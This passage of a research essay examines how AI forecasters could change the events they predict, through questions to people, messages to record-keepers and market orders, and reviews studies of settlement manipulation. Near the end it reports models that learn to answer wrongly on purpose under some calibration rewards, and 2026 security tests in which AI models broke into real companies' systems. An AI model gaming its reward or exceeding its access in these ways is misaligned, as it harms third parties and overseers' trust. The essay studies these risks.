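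*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood et al., 2016) combined 116 tests with about 55,000 participants and found that asking people what they intended or expected to do had an average effect of 0.24 on their later behaviour. The effect was larger in laboratories (0.38) than in the field (0.17), and it shrank as the time between question and action increased. Questions about risky or undesirable behaviour had no significant effect.

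Wood and colleagues used only published studies, which tends to inflate the average because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. The small studies did show suspiciously large effects. A standard correction, which estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in, added 18 studies and lowered the average to 0.15.

*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 randomised trials involving about 104,000 people. The trials covered behaviours such as attending screening, getting vaccinated and drinking alcohol. The average effect was 0.06, and this review also found signs of publication bias. In six of the trials, with 59,000 people in total, the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result or pick a flattering one. The average effect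 in those six was −0.02, which is consistent with no effect.

*The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (Long, Huberts and colleagues, 2025), the newest of these reviews, is more favourable to the effect. It examined health questionnaires for patients and found that answering them made the measured response, such as attending a check-up, 1.17 times as likely. This estimate comes from 13 interventions in seven articles, and the results varied widely. The most recent article in the review dates from 2018. At least one intervention combined the questionnaire with a wearable activity monitor, and another with an attempt to motivate people.

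| Estimate | Average effect | Share who act if asked, when 50% would act anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all tests | 0.24 | 62% |
| Wood and colleagues, corrected for missing studies | 0.15 | 57.5% |
| Miles and colleagues, all trials | 0.06 | 53% |
| Miles and colleagues, trials registered in advance | −0.02 | 49% |
| Long and colleagues, patients | 1.17 times as likely | 58.5% |

The trials registered in advance deserve the most weight, but they don't prove that the effect is zero, because they cover only a few health behaviours and their results vary widely. Miles and colleagues also averaged the 22 trials with the lowest risk of bias, judged instead by criteria such as blinding and missing data, and found an effect of 0.07. Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but small and inconsistent. In a commentary on the review by Wood and colleagues, Rodrigues, French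 and Sniehotta (2016) call the case for using the effect in public health limited.

Other researchers are more confident that asking changes behaviour. UC Irvine's *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016) describes a meta-analysis of 104 studies with more than 2 million participants, which concluded that questions can produce consistent and significant changes. But a large total sample doesn't remove publication bias if studies with null results were never published. A reasonable guess is that a forecaster's single question to a member of the public changes the likelihood of the behaviour it asks about by between zero and a few percentage points.

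### Why a question might change what people do

*A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*, by the same group (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues), notes that researchers have proposed many explanations. The simplest is about attention, that a question about the bridge brings to mind what the councillor already thinks of it, which makes her more likely to act on that view. Wood and colleagues found some support for this, since the effect was larger where people probably had a favourable attitude and had actually answered the question, but this explained less than 0.1% of the variation between studies.

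Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs or statements. Someone who has said she will vote can avoid this discomfort by voting or, as UC Irvine points out, by persuading herself that voting isn't very important. Spangenberg and colleagues favour this account. Wood and colleagues tested it by rating how uncomfortable people would feel in each study if their behaviour didn't match their answer. Studies with higher discomfort ratings did not show larger effects. The test is fairly weak, because the ratings were the reviewers' own estimates of how other people would be likely to feel.

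A question may also lead people to make a commitment or a plan. Greenwald and colleagues suggested that people predict they will vote partly out of vanity, then remember the prediction and use it as a guide. The planning questions in Pennsylvania work more directly, because someone who has decided to vote at eight on the way to work has less left to arrange.

Finally, people can take a question as a sign that others care about the answer. Messages that make this explicit have had much larger effects than plain questions. In a 2006 Michigan primary, a mailing that listed the recent voting records of the recipient and their neighbours raised turnout by 8.1 points, compared with 1.8 points for a mailing that only urged people to do their civic duty. A councillor who gets a stranger's email about the bridge may similarly conclude that the public is watching, even if the forecaster didn't mean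 to suggest it.

### When the asker is an AI

The experiments in these reviews predate AI systems that can conduct a convincing interview, so how well they apply to an AI interviewer depends on which explanation is right. If a question changes behaviour by drawing attention or prompting planning, the effect depends mainly on the wording and should be much the same when the councillor knows that an AI wrote it.

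In 104 of the 116 tests that Wood and colleagues collected, people answered on paper, online or on a laboratory computer. The average effect in these tests was 0.24, almost the same as the 0.22 in the 12 tests where a person asked by phone or face to face. This is some indirect evidence that the effect doesn't depend on a person asking the questions aloud. It might still depend on people expecting someone to read their answers, since people who fill in a form usually assume that a researcher will.

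People could feel less committed to what they tell an AI, because breaking their word to a program may be less embarrassing. But an AI interviewer could create mild pressure by promising a follow-up call, if respondents expect a person to see the result. Gerber and Green describe an experiment in which telling recipients in a mailing that they might get a call after the election raised turnout by a quarter of a percentage point.

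How strongly a message suggests that others care depends on who appears to have sent it. In one experiment, emails from the official registrar of voters raised turnout slightly, while identical emails from a non-partisan group had no effect. The councillor would learn little about what residents want from an email that clearly comes from an automated forecaster, but one that reads like a resident's letter could mislead her. Disclosing that the forecaster trades on prediction markets could also affect her behaviour, because she would learn that people are betting on her vote.

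In consumer experiments, asking people about their intentions also had less effect if they had learned that such questions can be attempts to persuade. Telling the councillor that the sender is an AI would not warn her that the question might influence her, but a forecaster could tell her both.

An AI can also ask far more often than a human interviewer. If each of 300 runs on the bridge question emailed the councillor, she could hardly treat the messages as routine correspondence. The studies in these reviews are little help in predicting her reaction, because nearly all of those that Long and colleagues examined questioned people only once.

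A phone call to a business can change the event being forecast without persuading anyone, if the owner hasn't yet decided what to do. Suppose a forecasting question asks whether a café will open on Easter Monday, and the café's online listing settles it. A voice agent rings to ask. The owner hasn't thought about it, so she decides on the spot to stay closed and updates the listing. The call has changed both the event and the record that settles the question. The turnout experiments don't show how often this would happen.

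### Nine councillors and a million voters

The same effect on each person can matter a great deal in a small vote and hardly at all in a large one. We can generously assume that being asked makes a councillor more likely to vote for closure by either the 2 points that Nickerson and Rogers measured for a question about intentions or the 7.5 points implied by Wood and colleagues' corrected average.

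If the other eight councillors are split four to four and the ninth is a toss-up, asking her a question raises the chance of closure by the full 2 or 7.5 points. If all nine are independent toss-ups, each has the deciding vote only when the other eight split evenly, which happens 70 times in 256 (about 27%). Asking one councillor then raises the chance of closure by only about 27% as much.

For the election, suppose that a million people are registered, 43% of them vote, and the race between two candidates is even. The margin between them has a standard deviation of four percentage points, or 17,200 votes. The forecaster polls 1,000 people. A turnout effect of 2 points adds 20 voters, and one of 7.5 points adds 75. This example assumes the extreme case, in which all the extra voters support the same candidate.

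| Decision | People asked | Chance if the effect is 2 points | Chance if the effect is 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, other eight split evenly | 1 | 52% | 57.5% |
| Council, all nine undecided | 1 | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Council, all nine undecided | 9 | 54.9% | 67.9% |
| Election, one million registered | 1,000 | 50.05% | 50.17% |

Each chance starts at 50%. Polling 1,000 voters changes the election less than asking a single councillor changes the council vote. In practice, some of the people polled would support each candidate, so most of the extra votes would cancel out. But if all million voters were phoned and the 2-point effect held for everyone, 20,000 more people would vote, enough to decide the answer to many questions about whether turnout will pass a given level.

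The council figures are probably too high for a neutral question. Experiments mostly find the effect for actions people approve of, such as voting or getting a check-up, and councillors disagree about whether the bridge should close. A question about attendance is closer to what the turnout researchers studied. If closure needs one busy supporter to turn up in order to pass, asking "Will you be there on the 30th?" may affect the result more than asking "How will you vote?"

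Even the higher figures are well below the 30-point change assumed for an email in the earlier bridge example. An email might have that large an effect if it prompted an undecided councillor to read a damning report, but these experiments give little reason to expect it from the question alone. If a question moves an even vote to 52%, the influence gain is 0.0004, so the score gives the forecaster almost no reason to ask it to gain influence.

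### Writing to the person who keeps the record

A message to whoever controls the resolution source may give that person a reason to edit the page that settles the question. The turnout experiments are a poor guide to the effect of such messages because the sender is usually disputing a fact, and the recipient can change the record in a minute.

In March 2026, human bettors went to great lengths to get such an edit. On 10 March, during the war between Israel and Iran, the journalist Emanuel Fabian reported on the *Times of Israel* live blog that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and injured nobody. Bettors on Polymarket had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the market's rules, a missile that Israel intercepted did not count, even if it landed on Israeli territory.

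Fabian (2026) writes in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* that a man emailed him later that day, arguing that only a fragment of an interceptor had fallen and asking him to update the report or explain why it was right. Fabian replied that the footage showed a warhead exploding. More emails and messages arrived over the next two days. Someone circulated a fake screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree to a correction, and others then asked him whether it was real. An acquaintance of another journalist admitted betting on Polymarket and offered that journalist a share of the winnings for getting Fabian to change the story.

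The messages then turned into threats. One sender said Fabian was about to cost "us" $900,000, mentioned his parents and siblings, and set deadlines for a correction. The *Washington Post* reviewed one of the threatening messages for its report on the case, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried. Fabian went to the police and did not change his report. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

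The bettors failed to change the record, so the case is evidence only of the incentive to try. It is still useful because a forecaster trying to predict how the market would settle would have good reason to send something very similar to the first email, which was polite, specific and relevant. The settlement depended on whether the missile had been intercepted.

Even an honest inquiry of this kind could affect the outcome. If the report were wrong, a conscientious journalist would check and correct it, and the market might settle differently because the forecaster had asked. The correction would make the record more accurate, but the forecaster would have helped to cause it and learned of it before anyone else. If the report were right, the journalist's reply could still influence traders. Fabian's first answer included an argument about the size of the explosion, and anyone who received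 such a reply could post it, or forge a different one as the makers of the fake screenshot did.

Repetition also makes honest inquiries look like pressure. Fabian found it strange to hear from two people about the same minor detail within a day. A journalist who received one polite question from each of 300 runs of a forecasting system could not easily tell them from an organised campaign, even if no run knew about the others.

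## Market orders: evidence from prediction markets and the assets behind them

The bettors who pressed Fabian to change his report had already bought their contracts. A forecaster might place an order earlier, while it is still estimating the probability. The order can change the price that other people read as a forecast. If the forecaster trades an asset such as Bitcoin, the order can change the price that settles a contract. An order can also give a financial stake in the event to someone who can influence it. Experiments and trading records document both price effects, but the evidence on stakes is mostly theoretical.

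### Why a forecaster would trade before it forecasts

The simplest reason for a forecaster to trade is to profit from its forecast. If it correctly gives the bridge a 60% chance of closing, it makes money on average by buying closure contracts at 50 cents. Some developers score their models by trading profit, so those models search the web and place orders in the same run.

A trader may also place an order to see how the market responds. *Exploratory Trading* (Clark-Joseph, 2012) found signs of this in the very busy market for S&P 500 futures. The data covered about six weeks in 2010 and showed which account had sent each order. Of 30 high-frequency traders, whose programs react within milliseconds, eight made money overall on the trades they initiated. All eight consistently lost money on the smallest of those trades.

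Clark-Joseph argues that the small losses paid for information. Traders in this market can easily predict whether the next orders will be to buy or to sell, but it is much harder to predict whether sellers will put up new offers after someone buys. If they don't, further buying will raise the price, and a trader who buys first can profit.

The paper's model shows when a test order is worthwhile. Suppose trading costs 0.6 ticks per contract (a tick is the smallest possible price step), sellers fail to replace their offers 30% of the time, and a predictable wave of orders arrives 80% of the time. Both happen together 24% of the time, and a trader who knows when they do can make 0.4 ticks on each of 20 contracts, or 8 ticks. The average gain is therefore 1.92 ticks, which is more than the 0.6 ticks lost on a test order for one contract.

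The trading records fit the model. After one of the eight traders placed a small order, the changes in the waiting offers helped explain that trader's profits on its next, larger orders. Everyone could see those changes, but they explained little or nothing about anyone else's profits. Clark-Joseph compares the trader to a driver who sees a light turn green as she arrives. She knows why she arrived at that moment, so she can judge better than a pedestrian whether her car triggered the light. A forecaster therefore has a reason to place its own order even when it can watch other people's.

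These test orders revealed how the price would respond to trading. This information is less useful to a forecaster that only has to state a probability, but it could still learn how confident other traders are by seeing whether they push the price back. *Adaptive Execution* (2012) points out that a trader can also learn about price impact from its ordinary trades, so a forecaster that already trades for profit may not need test orders.

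Sometimes a forecaster can get a price without trading. In many bond and derivatives markets, a customer sends a request for quote to several dealers and accepts the best reply. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that sending a request to many dealers reveals what the customer intends to do. In the model in *Competition and Information Leakage* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2024), each additional dealer increases competition, but a dealer who loses the auction knows an order is coming and may trade ahead of it. This helps explain why large investors contact few dealers and often ask for both a buying and a selling price, which hides which way they want to trade.

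A forecaster might request quotes only to learn what dealers think, with no intention of trading. The dealers wouldn't know that. If they traded ahead of the order they expected, the request alone could move the price.

### How much an order moves the price

Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. In one widely used formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, a number called b sets how hard the price is to move. Raising the price from p₀ to p₁ requires this many contracts:

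b × [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

and costs

b × ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)).

With b = 100, a forecaster would have to buy 40.5 contracts to raise the price of closure from 0.50 to 0.60. The contracts would cost $22.31, or about 55 cents each. With b = 1,000, spending the same $22.31 would raise the price only to about 0.51.

If the forecaster believes that the chance of closure is 50%, it expects its 40.5 contracts to pay $20.27, a loss of $2.04. If it believes the chance is 60%, it expects them to pay $24.33, a profit of $2.01. Buying more wouldn't raise its expected profit, because each further contract would cost over 60 cents. The market therefore acts as a proper scoring rule, in which a trader does best by moving the price to the probability it believes, provided that its trade doesn't affect the event.

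The forecaster can use the formula to calculate a trade's immediate price impact without trading, but it can't calculate how other people will react. Many larger exchanges use an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, instead of a formula. The forecaster can often see the current offers, but, as in the futures market, it can't tell which ones traders will replace or withdraw.

### How long the change lasts

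Older research suggested that other traders soon reverse an uninformed order's effect on prices. In an experiment published in 1998, Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Rhode and Strumpf studied historical attempts to manipulate election betting markets and found that prices soon recovered. Hanson and Oprea (2009) argued that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate, because better-informed traders can profit by correcting mispriced contracts.

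Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested the question with a much larger experiment on the website Manifold. They randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They placed orders that raised the price by five percentage points in the first group and lowered it by five in the second, and they did not trade in the third. Because they chose the direction at random, their orders contained no information about the events, much like a test order from a forecaster with no view on the outcome.

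| Time after the order | Gap between raised and lowered prices | Share of the change undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Manifold uses a play currency that users could convert into charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost more than the equivalent of $2 to move by five points, so even a tiny order can affect a market for weeks.

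They later ran a similar experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again moved part of the way back, perhaps faster than in the earlier experiment, but those in the raised group stayed higher on average for at least six days.

The markets in the main experiment had an average of only 27 traders when the orders arrived. Within a week, traders undid 33% of the resulting price change in markets with more traders than the median, but only 17% in the others. They undid 47% in markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% elsewhere. Rasooly and Rozzi had expected this second difference, because an independent estimate gives traders less reason to learn from the market price, but the difference was only weakly significant.

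These findings are compatible with the older ones. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on informed traders who notice a wrong price and have enough money to correct it. A small market on a council vote may have no such traders. Bettors at a racetrack tend to agree on roughly what the odds should be. Rasooly and Rozzi's changes were small enough to look plausible, so even an attentive trader might have taken them for news. Their results are weaker evidence about the largest markets, which nobody could move by four points for $15.

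The experiment also provides a little evidence on whether changing a price changes the event. By the sixtieth day, 46 of the markets had settled at prices close to 0 or 100, so any remaining gap between the groups would mean that the events had happened more often in one group. The estimated gap was 8.6 points with a standard error of 18, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive. The other results show only that the orders changed the forecasts people saw.

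### Reading back one's own price

A forecaster can mislead itself with its own order. Suppose it starts at 50%, raises the market price to 0.60 as a test, and later looks up the price as evidence. If it gives the market price and its own estimate equal weight, its forecast rises to 55%, although it has learned nothing about the bridge. One copy of a forecaster can make the same mistake with another copy's order.

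In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, the effect of an uninformed order lasts longer when traders give more weight to the market price. If they adopt the market price completely, the effect is permanent, because nobody thinks the new price is wrong. A market in which many forecasters treat the price as a starting point would therefore be slow to correct an accidental order.

A forecaster that remembers the old price can still make the error. Suppose its order pushed the price from 0.50 to 0.60, and the price now stands at 0.57. Comparing 0.57 with 0.50, the forecaster might conclude that opinion has moved towards closure. But since the order, other traders have sold about 12 more contracts than they have bought. Subtracting the forecaster's own 40.5 contracts in the formula gives a price of 0.47.

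But 0.47 isn't necessarily the right reading either. A trader who thinks the probability is 55% would sell at 60 cents and would have bought at 50, so the sales show only that somebody thought 0.60 was too high. The forecaster can't tell from the price alone where the market would have traded without its order. It could record the price before its first trade and look for evidence elsewhere, such as on another exchange, although traders there may have copied the price it moved.

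### Bitcoin's price in the last ten seconds

An order can also change the record that settles a contract. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, the start and end prices were single readings from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Someone who held the contract could try to win by buying Bitcoin just before the window ended.

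The contract's launch on 12 February 2026 was a natural experiment. Dai and colleagues divided each five-minute window into ten-second slices and measured trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Between July and early October 2025, before Polymarket offered contracts of this type, the last slice looked much like the others. After the launch, net order flow (the difference between buying and selling) in the last ten seconds, measured relative to earlier slices, was about 50% higher than before. Price movements in those seconds were about 15% larger.

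The extra trading was concentrated in windows where it could change the result. In about 6% of windows, the contract traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. The jump in order flow in these near-even windows was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. Price changes caused by real news normally last, but about a quarter of the price movement in the near-even windows reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others.

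Dai and colleagues then flagged the 10% of windows with the largest final bursts relative to ordinary trading in the same window. The 1,613 flagged windows were disproportionately at night and on weekends, when fewer people trade and a given order moves the price further. In flagged windows where one side had at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the end and the burst went against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for such near-certain sides in unflagged windows.

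That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation. Any large burst of selling will overturn some narrow leads, whatever the sellers' motive. Dai and colleagues took the 1% figure from windows that they had not selected for trading against the favourite. A fairer comparison would use equally large bursts of selling from before the contract existed.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract had a much weaker effect, although it settled in the same way and was the most heavily traded contract of its type before the five-minute one was introduced. Order flow in its last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on prices and no reversal afterwards. Dai and colleagues explain that ordinary trading usually moves Bitcoin's price well away from its starting level over a longer window, so a late order of the same size is less likely to decide the result.

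The clearest test came when Polymarket changed the settlement rule. Dai and colleagues posted a first version of the study in June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it in July. In August, Polymarket switched to average prices, and from 14 August the five-minute contract used a 60-second average. Under that rule, an order that moves Bitcoin's price for only the last ten seconds has a sixth of its former effect on the settlement price.

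| Period in 2026 | Settlement price | Extra order flow in last ten seconds | Near-certain side loses, large burst against it | Near-certain side loses, windows without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to April | Single reading | 50% | 34% | 1% |
| May to early August | Single reading | 30% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Mid-August to October | 60-second average | 13% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

For the last period, Dai and colleagues measured each side's chance a minute before the close, when the averaging begins. The extra concentration of order flow in near-even windows also disappeared. They found little sign that traders had instead spread their orders over the whole minute.

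### Manipulation, hedging and luck

Some of this trading may be hedging. A dealer who has sold many contracts that pay out if Bitcoin rises can offset its losses from a rise by buying Bitcoin. Enough of this buying could push the price across the contract's threshold without anyone intending to change the result.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that dealers' hedging explains the late bursts of Bitcoin orders. When one side is almost certain to win, the contract's value barely responds to small changes in Bitcoin's price, so dealers have almost nothing to hedge. Yet the bursts overturned many of those near-certain results. Dealers also built up their positions gradually, while the Bitcoin orders arrived all at once at the end.

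The argument about timing is weaker in near-even windows, where the contract becomes far more sensitive to Bitcoin's price in the last seconds, so a hedger also has reason to trade late. Hedging may therefore account for some of the extra trading in those windows. If so, it would be accidental influence, because the hedgers would be changing results while trying only to protect themselves.

Dai and colleagues also try to identify the manipulators. Every trade on Polymarket appears on a public blockchain under a digital wallet's address, so they could calculate each wallet's profits. They label a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five flagged windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Together they gained $8.2 million in the flagged windows and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the flagged windows.

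These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because choosing wallets by their profits guarantees that the chosen group made money. Among 243,000 wallets, some would have won $2,000 by luck, and those wallets would also break even elsewhere. The rule also classifies a dealer as a manipulator if the dealer earned enough in those windows. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the rule selects for profit, not manipulation. The Binance data don't show who placed the Bitcoin orders, so they can't match the orders to the wallets.

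The same problem affects the profits after the rule change. Dai and colleagues identified 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in flagged windows in the 79 days before the change. Over an equally long period afterwards, the same wallets made only $8,000 in such windows. Some of that fall is to be expected when wallets are picked for their past profits. A better test would choose wallets by their profits in half of the flagged windows and check whether they also profited in the other half.

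The evidence from Bitcoin trading doesn't depend on how the study classifies wallets. The bursts appeared when the contract launched, were largest where they could change the result, partly reversed within seconds, and mostly disappeared when they could no longer change the result. Deliberate manipulation best explains most of this pattern.

### What this means for a forecaster's orders

The study shows that the settlement price can respond to an order that contains no information about the asset. A forecaster that bought a large amount of Bitcoin in the last ten seconds just to see how the market responded would push the price in the same way. But the Bitcoin traders weren't doing research, so the study can't show how often a forecaster would change a settlement price by accident.

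Size and timing make such an accident unlikely for Bitcoin. Binance handles about $3 million of Bitcoin trades in a typical five-minute window, so a $100 test order would almost never matter. The risk is greater for a small company's shares, where a modest order just before the market closes could change the closing price. Settling a contract on the average price over a longer period would protect it against orders that move the price by accident as well as those meant to.

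Even when prices recover, as in the older finding, a temporary price change can permanently alter the recorded outcome. Part of the Bitcoin price movement reversed within ten seconds, but by then the contract had already settled.

A forecaster's incentive to place an order also depends on how it is rewarded. Suppose a late order reduces a favourite's chance of winning from 99% to 66%. Even if the forecaster knows about the order and states 66%, its expected Brier loss rises from about 0.01 to 0.22, so the Brier score discourages it from placing the order. But for a trader who has bought a contract on the underdog at 5 cents, the order raises the average payout from 1 cent to 34 cents. Paying a forecaster according to its trading profit can therefore reward it for making an event less predictable, which the Brier score never does.

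### Traders who can decide the event

People who trade on an event sometimes control it. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) model this with two people, Alice and Bob. Each has a private opinion about a yes-or-no matter. Alice trades first, then Bob may trade, and afterwards both vote. The contract pays the average of their votes, so it pays 1 if both vote yes, 0.5 if they disagree, and 0 if both vote no.

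The price starts at 0.5. If Alice raises it, she does best to vote yes, whatever her opinion. Bob's best vote then depends on the price she leaves. One version of the model uses a quadratic rule, which pays each trader for reducing the squared error of the price. Suppose Alice leaves the price at 0.6. If Bob votes yes, the contract is worth 1 and he earns 0.4² = 0.16 by moving the price there. If he votes no, it is worth 0.5 and he earns 0.1² = 0.01, so he votes yes. If Alice had raised the price to 0.9, the two rewards would be reversed, and he would vote no.

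Bob is indifferent at a price of 0.75. When Alice expects him to trade and thinks he leans towards yes, she chooses that price to get his vote while keeping as much of the profit as possible. She earns 0.1875 and he earns 0.0625. In that case, the price determines how they split the profit and reveals little about their opinions. In one example, where Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's honest opinion is yes, she chooses 0.75 whenever he has more than about a 5% chance of trading. Below that chance, her price reflects her real estimate of the vote.

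A forecaster's order can change the rewards for someone who votes on the event. In a simpler case than Chakraborty and Das's, one undecided councillor controls the bridge vote and can also trade. The market uses the logarithmic rule with b = 100. When the closure contract is priced at 0.50, she can earn up to $69.31 by buying contracts on either result and then voting for it. If the forecaster's test order has raised the price to 0.60, she can earn up to $51.08 by voting for closure or $91.63 by voting against it. The test order, which cost the forecaster $22.31, has given her the chance to earn $40.55 more by keeping the bridge open than by closing it.

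The forecaster now has a stake as well, because its 40.5 contracts pay $40.55 if the council votes for closure. If it is judged by its trading profits, an email that raises the chance of closure from 50% to 80% is worth about $12 to it, even if it bought the contracts only as a test.

Few councillors would change a vote for $40, and they could lose their jobs for trading on their own votes. Chakraborty and Das chose a setting with very few voters to study the worst case, and they exclude large elections, where each person has little influence. But the amounts grow with the market. If b were 10,000, the same change in price would cost the forecaster $2,231 and give the councillor a $4,055 incentive to vote no.

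### Language models trading real money

Language models already place orders with real money. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days, from January to March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and a list of its positions, could search the web, and decided whether to trade. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its starting balance. The models also traded on Polymarket from February and lost 1.1% on average there.

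The models therefore alternated between trading and research, and each could see prices that its own earlier orders might have affected. Each model could also see its positions, which gave it some of the information needed to account for its own trades, but it wouldn't have information about which other models had moved a price.

No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market, or $1,500 at the start. Zhang and colleagues state that the positions were small compared with the money in the markets and could not materially affect prices. The system also checked each trade against the available offers. That makes the claim plausible, but the limit depends on the size of the model's account, not the market. The starting limit was about 95 times the average amount that Rasooly and Rozzi spent to move a price by four points on Manifold. On Kalshi, all six models chose from the same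 29 series of markets, so several could have bought the same contract at once.

Other live trading has been smaller. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, describe Raven-Agent, which had made a profit of $53.92 over 20 predictions on Polymarket and held $251.01 in open positions. One version of its forecasting component combines the model's estimates with probabilities implied by market prices, so an earlier order could in principle affect a later forecast, though the effect of orders this small would be negligible in any busy market. Wang and colleagues also note that every exploratory order on a live market costs real money, so large-scale trial and error is an impractical way to train a trading system there. They therefore gave Raven-Agent fixed risk limits that the language model can't override.

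Raven-Agent bets a quarter of the Kelly stake, the bet size that makes a bankroll grow fastest over time. Suppose it has $1,000, believes that closure has a 70% chance, and sees a price of 60 cents. It would then bet $62.50, but this calculation assumes that the order won't move the price. In the small market with b = 100, spending $28.77 would already raise the price to 0.70, and spending all $62.50 would raise it to about 0.79. The agent would pay more for the last contracts than it thought they were worth, and anyone reading the price would see a more confident forecast than the agent's own. Raven-Agent avoids markets with little money in them and reduces its stake when there are too few offers, which should prevent this if it measures the available offers accurately.

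## What AI agents have done, and how influence could be measured

The models in *Prediction Arena* did research and placed real orders, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether those orders changed any event. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv and two of the wider web found no experiment in which a language model forecasts a real event and also has the means to change it. A search this small could have missed one.

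Live forecasting tests don't fill the gap. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) describes a test in which four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. Before each match, the models gathered evidence with a web tool, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and placed a virtual $100 bet. Although the matches had not yet been played, the web searches and virtual bets could have little effect on them.

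The closest evidence comes from experiments in which models forecast their own behaviour, and from accidents in 2026 in which models acted on real systems during tests.

### Models that forecast their own behaviour

When a model answers a question and states its confidence, it is forecasting whether its answer is correct, which it partly controls. Even when it can't give a right answer, it can almost always deliberately give a wrong one. The model described earlier exploited this by answering "Unknown" with almost no confidence.

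Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses k times the squared error of its stated confidence. If it has a 50% chance of being right and says so, its expected score is 0.5 − 0.25k. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of zero, it scores 0. An honest attempt is therefore the better choice when k = 1, with an expected score of 0.25, but the worse choice when k = 3, with an expected score of −0.25. In training on reading and mathematics questions, Tan and colleagues found that models can learn to fail selectively under rewards that favor deliberate failure, as with k = 3, while rewards that favor honest attempts were resistant to this.

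*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already tested the k = 1 reward on a small open model. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model's accuracy was 62.1% and its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The model therefore learned to state its confidence accurately without giving up on hard questions.

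*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) applies the same concern to agents that use tools. Under one common reward, the lowest score for a correct answer is no higher than the highest score for a wrong one, so the paper proposes a reward with a gap between those two scores.

This remedy works because developers want correct answers. They have no preferred outcome for a council vote, and a bonus for closure would give the forecaster a reason to bring closure about. These experiments show that training on a score can lead a model to choose a predictable outcome when the outcome is its own answer, but not that a model would influence other people to produce one.

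In other experiments, the model had no evident reason to make its forecast come true. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) uses a game in which one player decides how much money to send to another. The model first forecast how much it would send and then played. Its average error mostly grew as it forecast further ahead, from one round to six. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an agent that forecast that it would message its operator next. It could have made the forecast correct by sending the message, but it read a file instead. This is a single anecdote, and nothing in the excerpt of the run suggests that the agent was rewarded for accuracy.

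*LLM Trading* (2025) is closer to the market orders discussed earlier. In each round of a simulated market, language models submitted price forecasts along with orders that helped set the price. The experiment was designed to study price bubbles. To test for influence, researchers could pay a random half of the traders for accurate forecasts and see whether their orders pushed the price towards their own forecasts more often than the other traders' orders did. The comparison is needed because traders who expect a higher price have an ordinary reason to buy, even if they aren't paid for accuracy.

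### The 2026 incidents

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The security firm Irregular was involved in all three companies' tests. Meta said a misconfiguration let its model reach the internet, where it exploited a weakness in another company's service (ABC News, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company, adding to worries*). Google's model entered three companies' systems in May while searching for information held by a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It stopped after identifying the companies as real (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

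The most detailed account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents across seven runs. In each run, the prompt asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits.

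Anthropic changed its judgement of these cases. Its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think that everything they reached was part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, which discounted evidence that the systems were real, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

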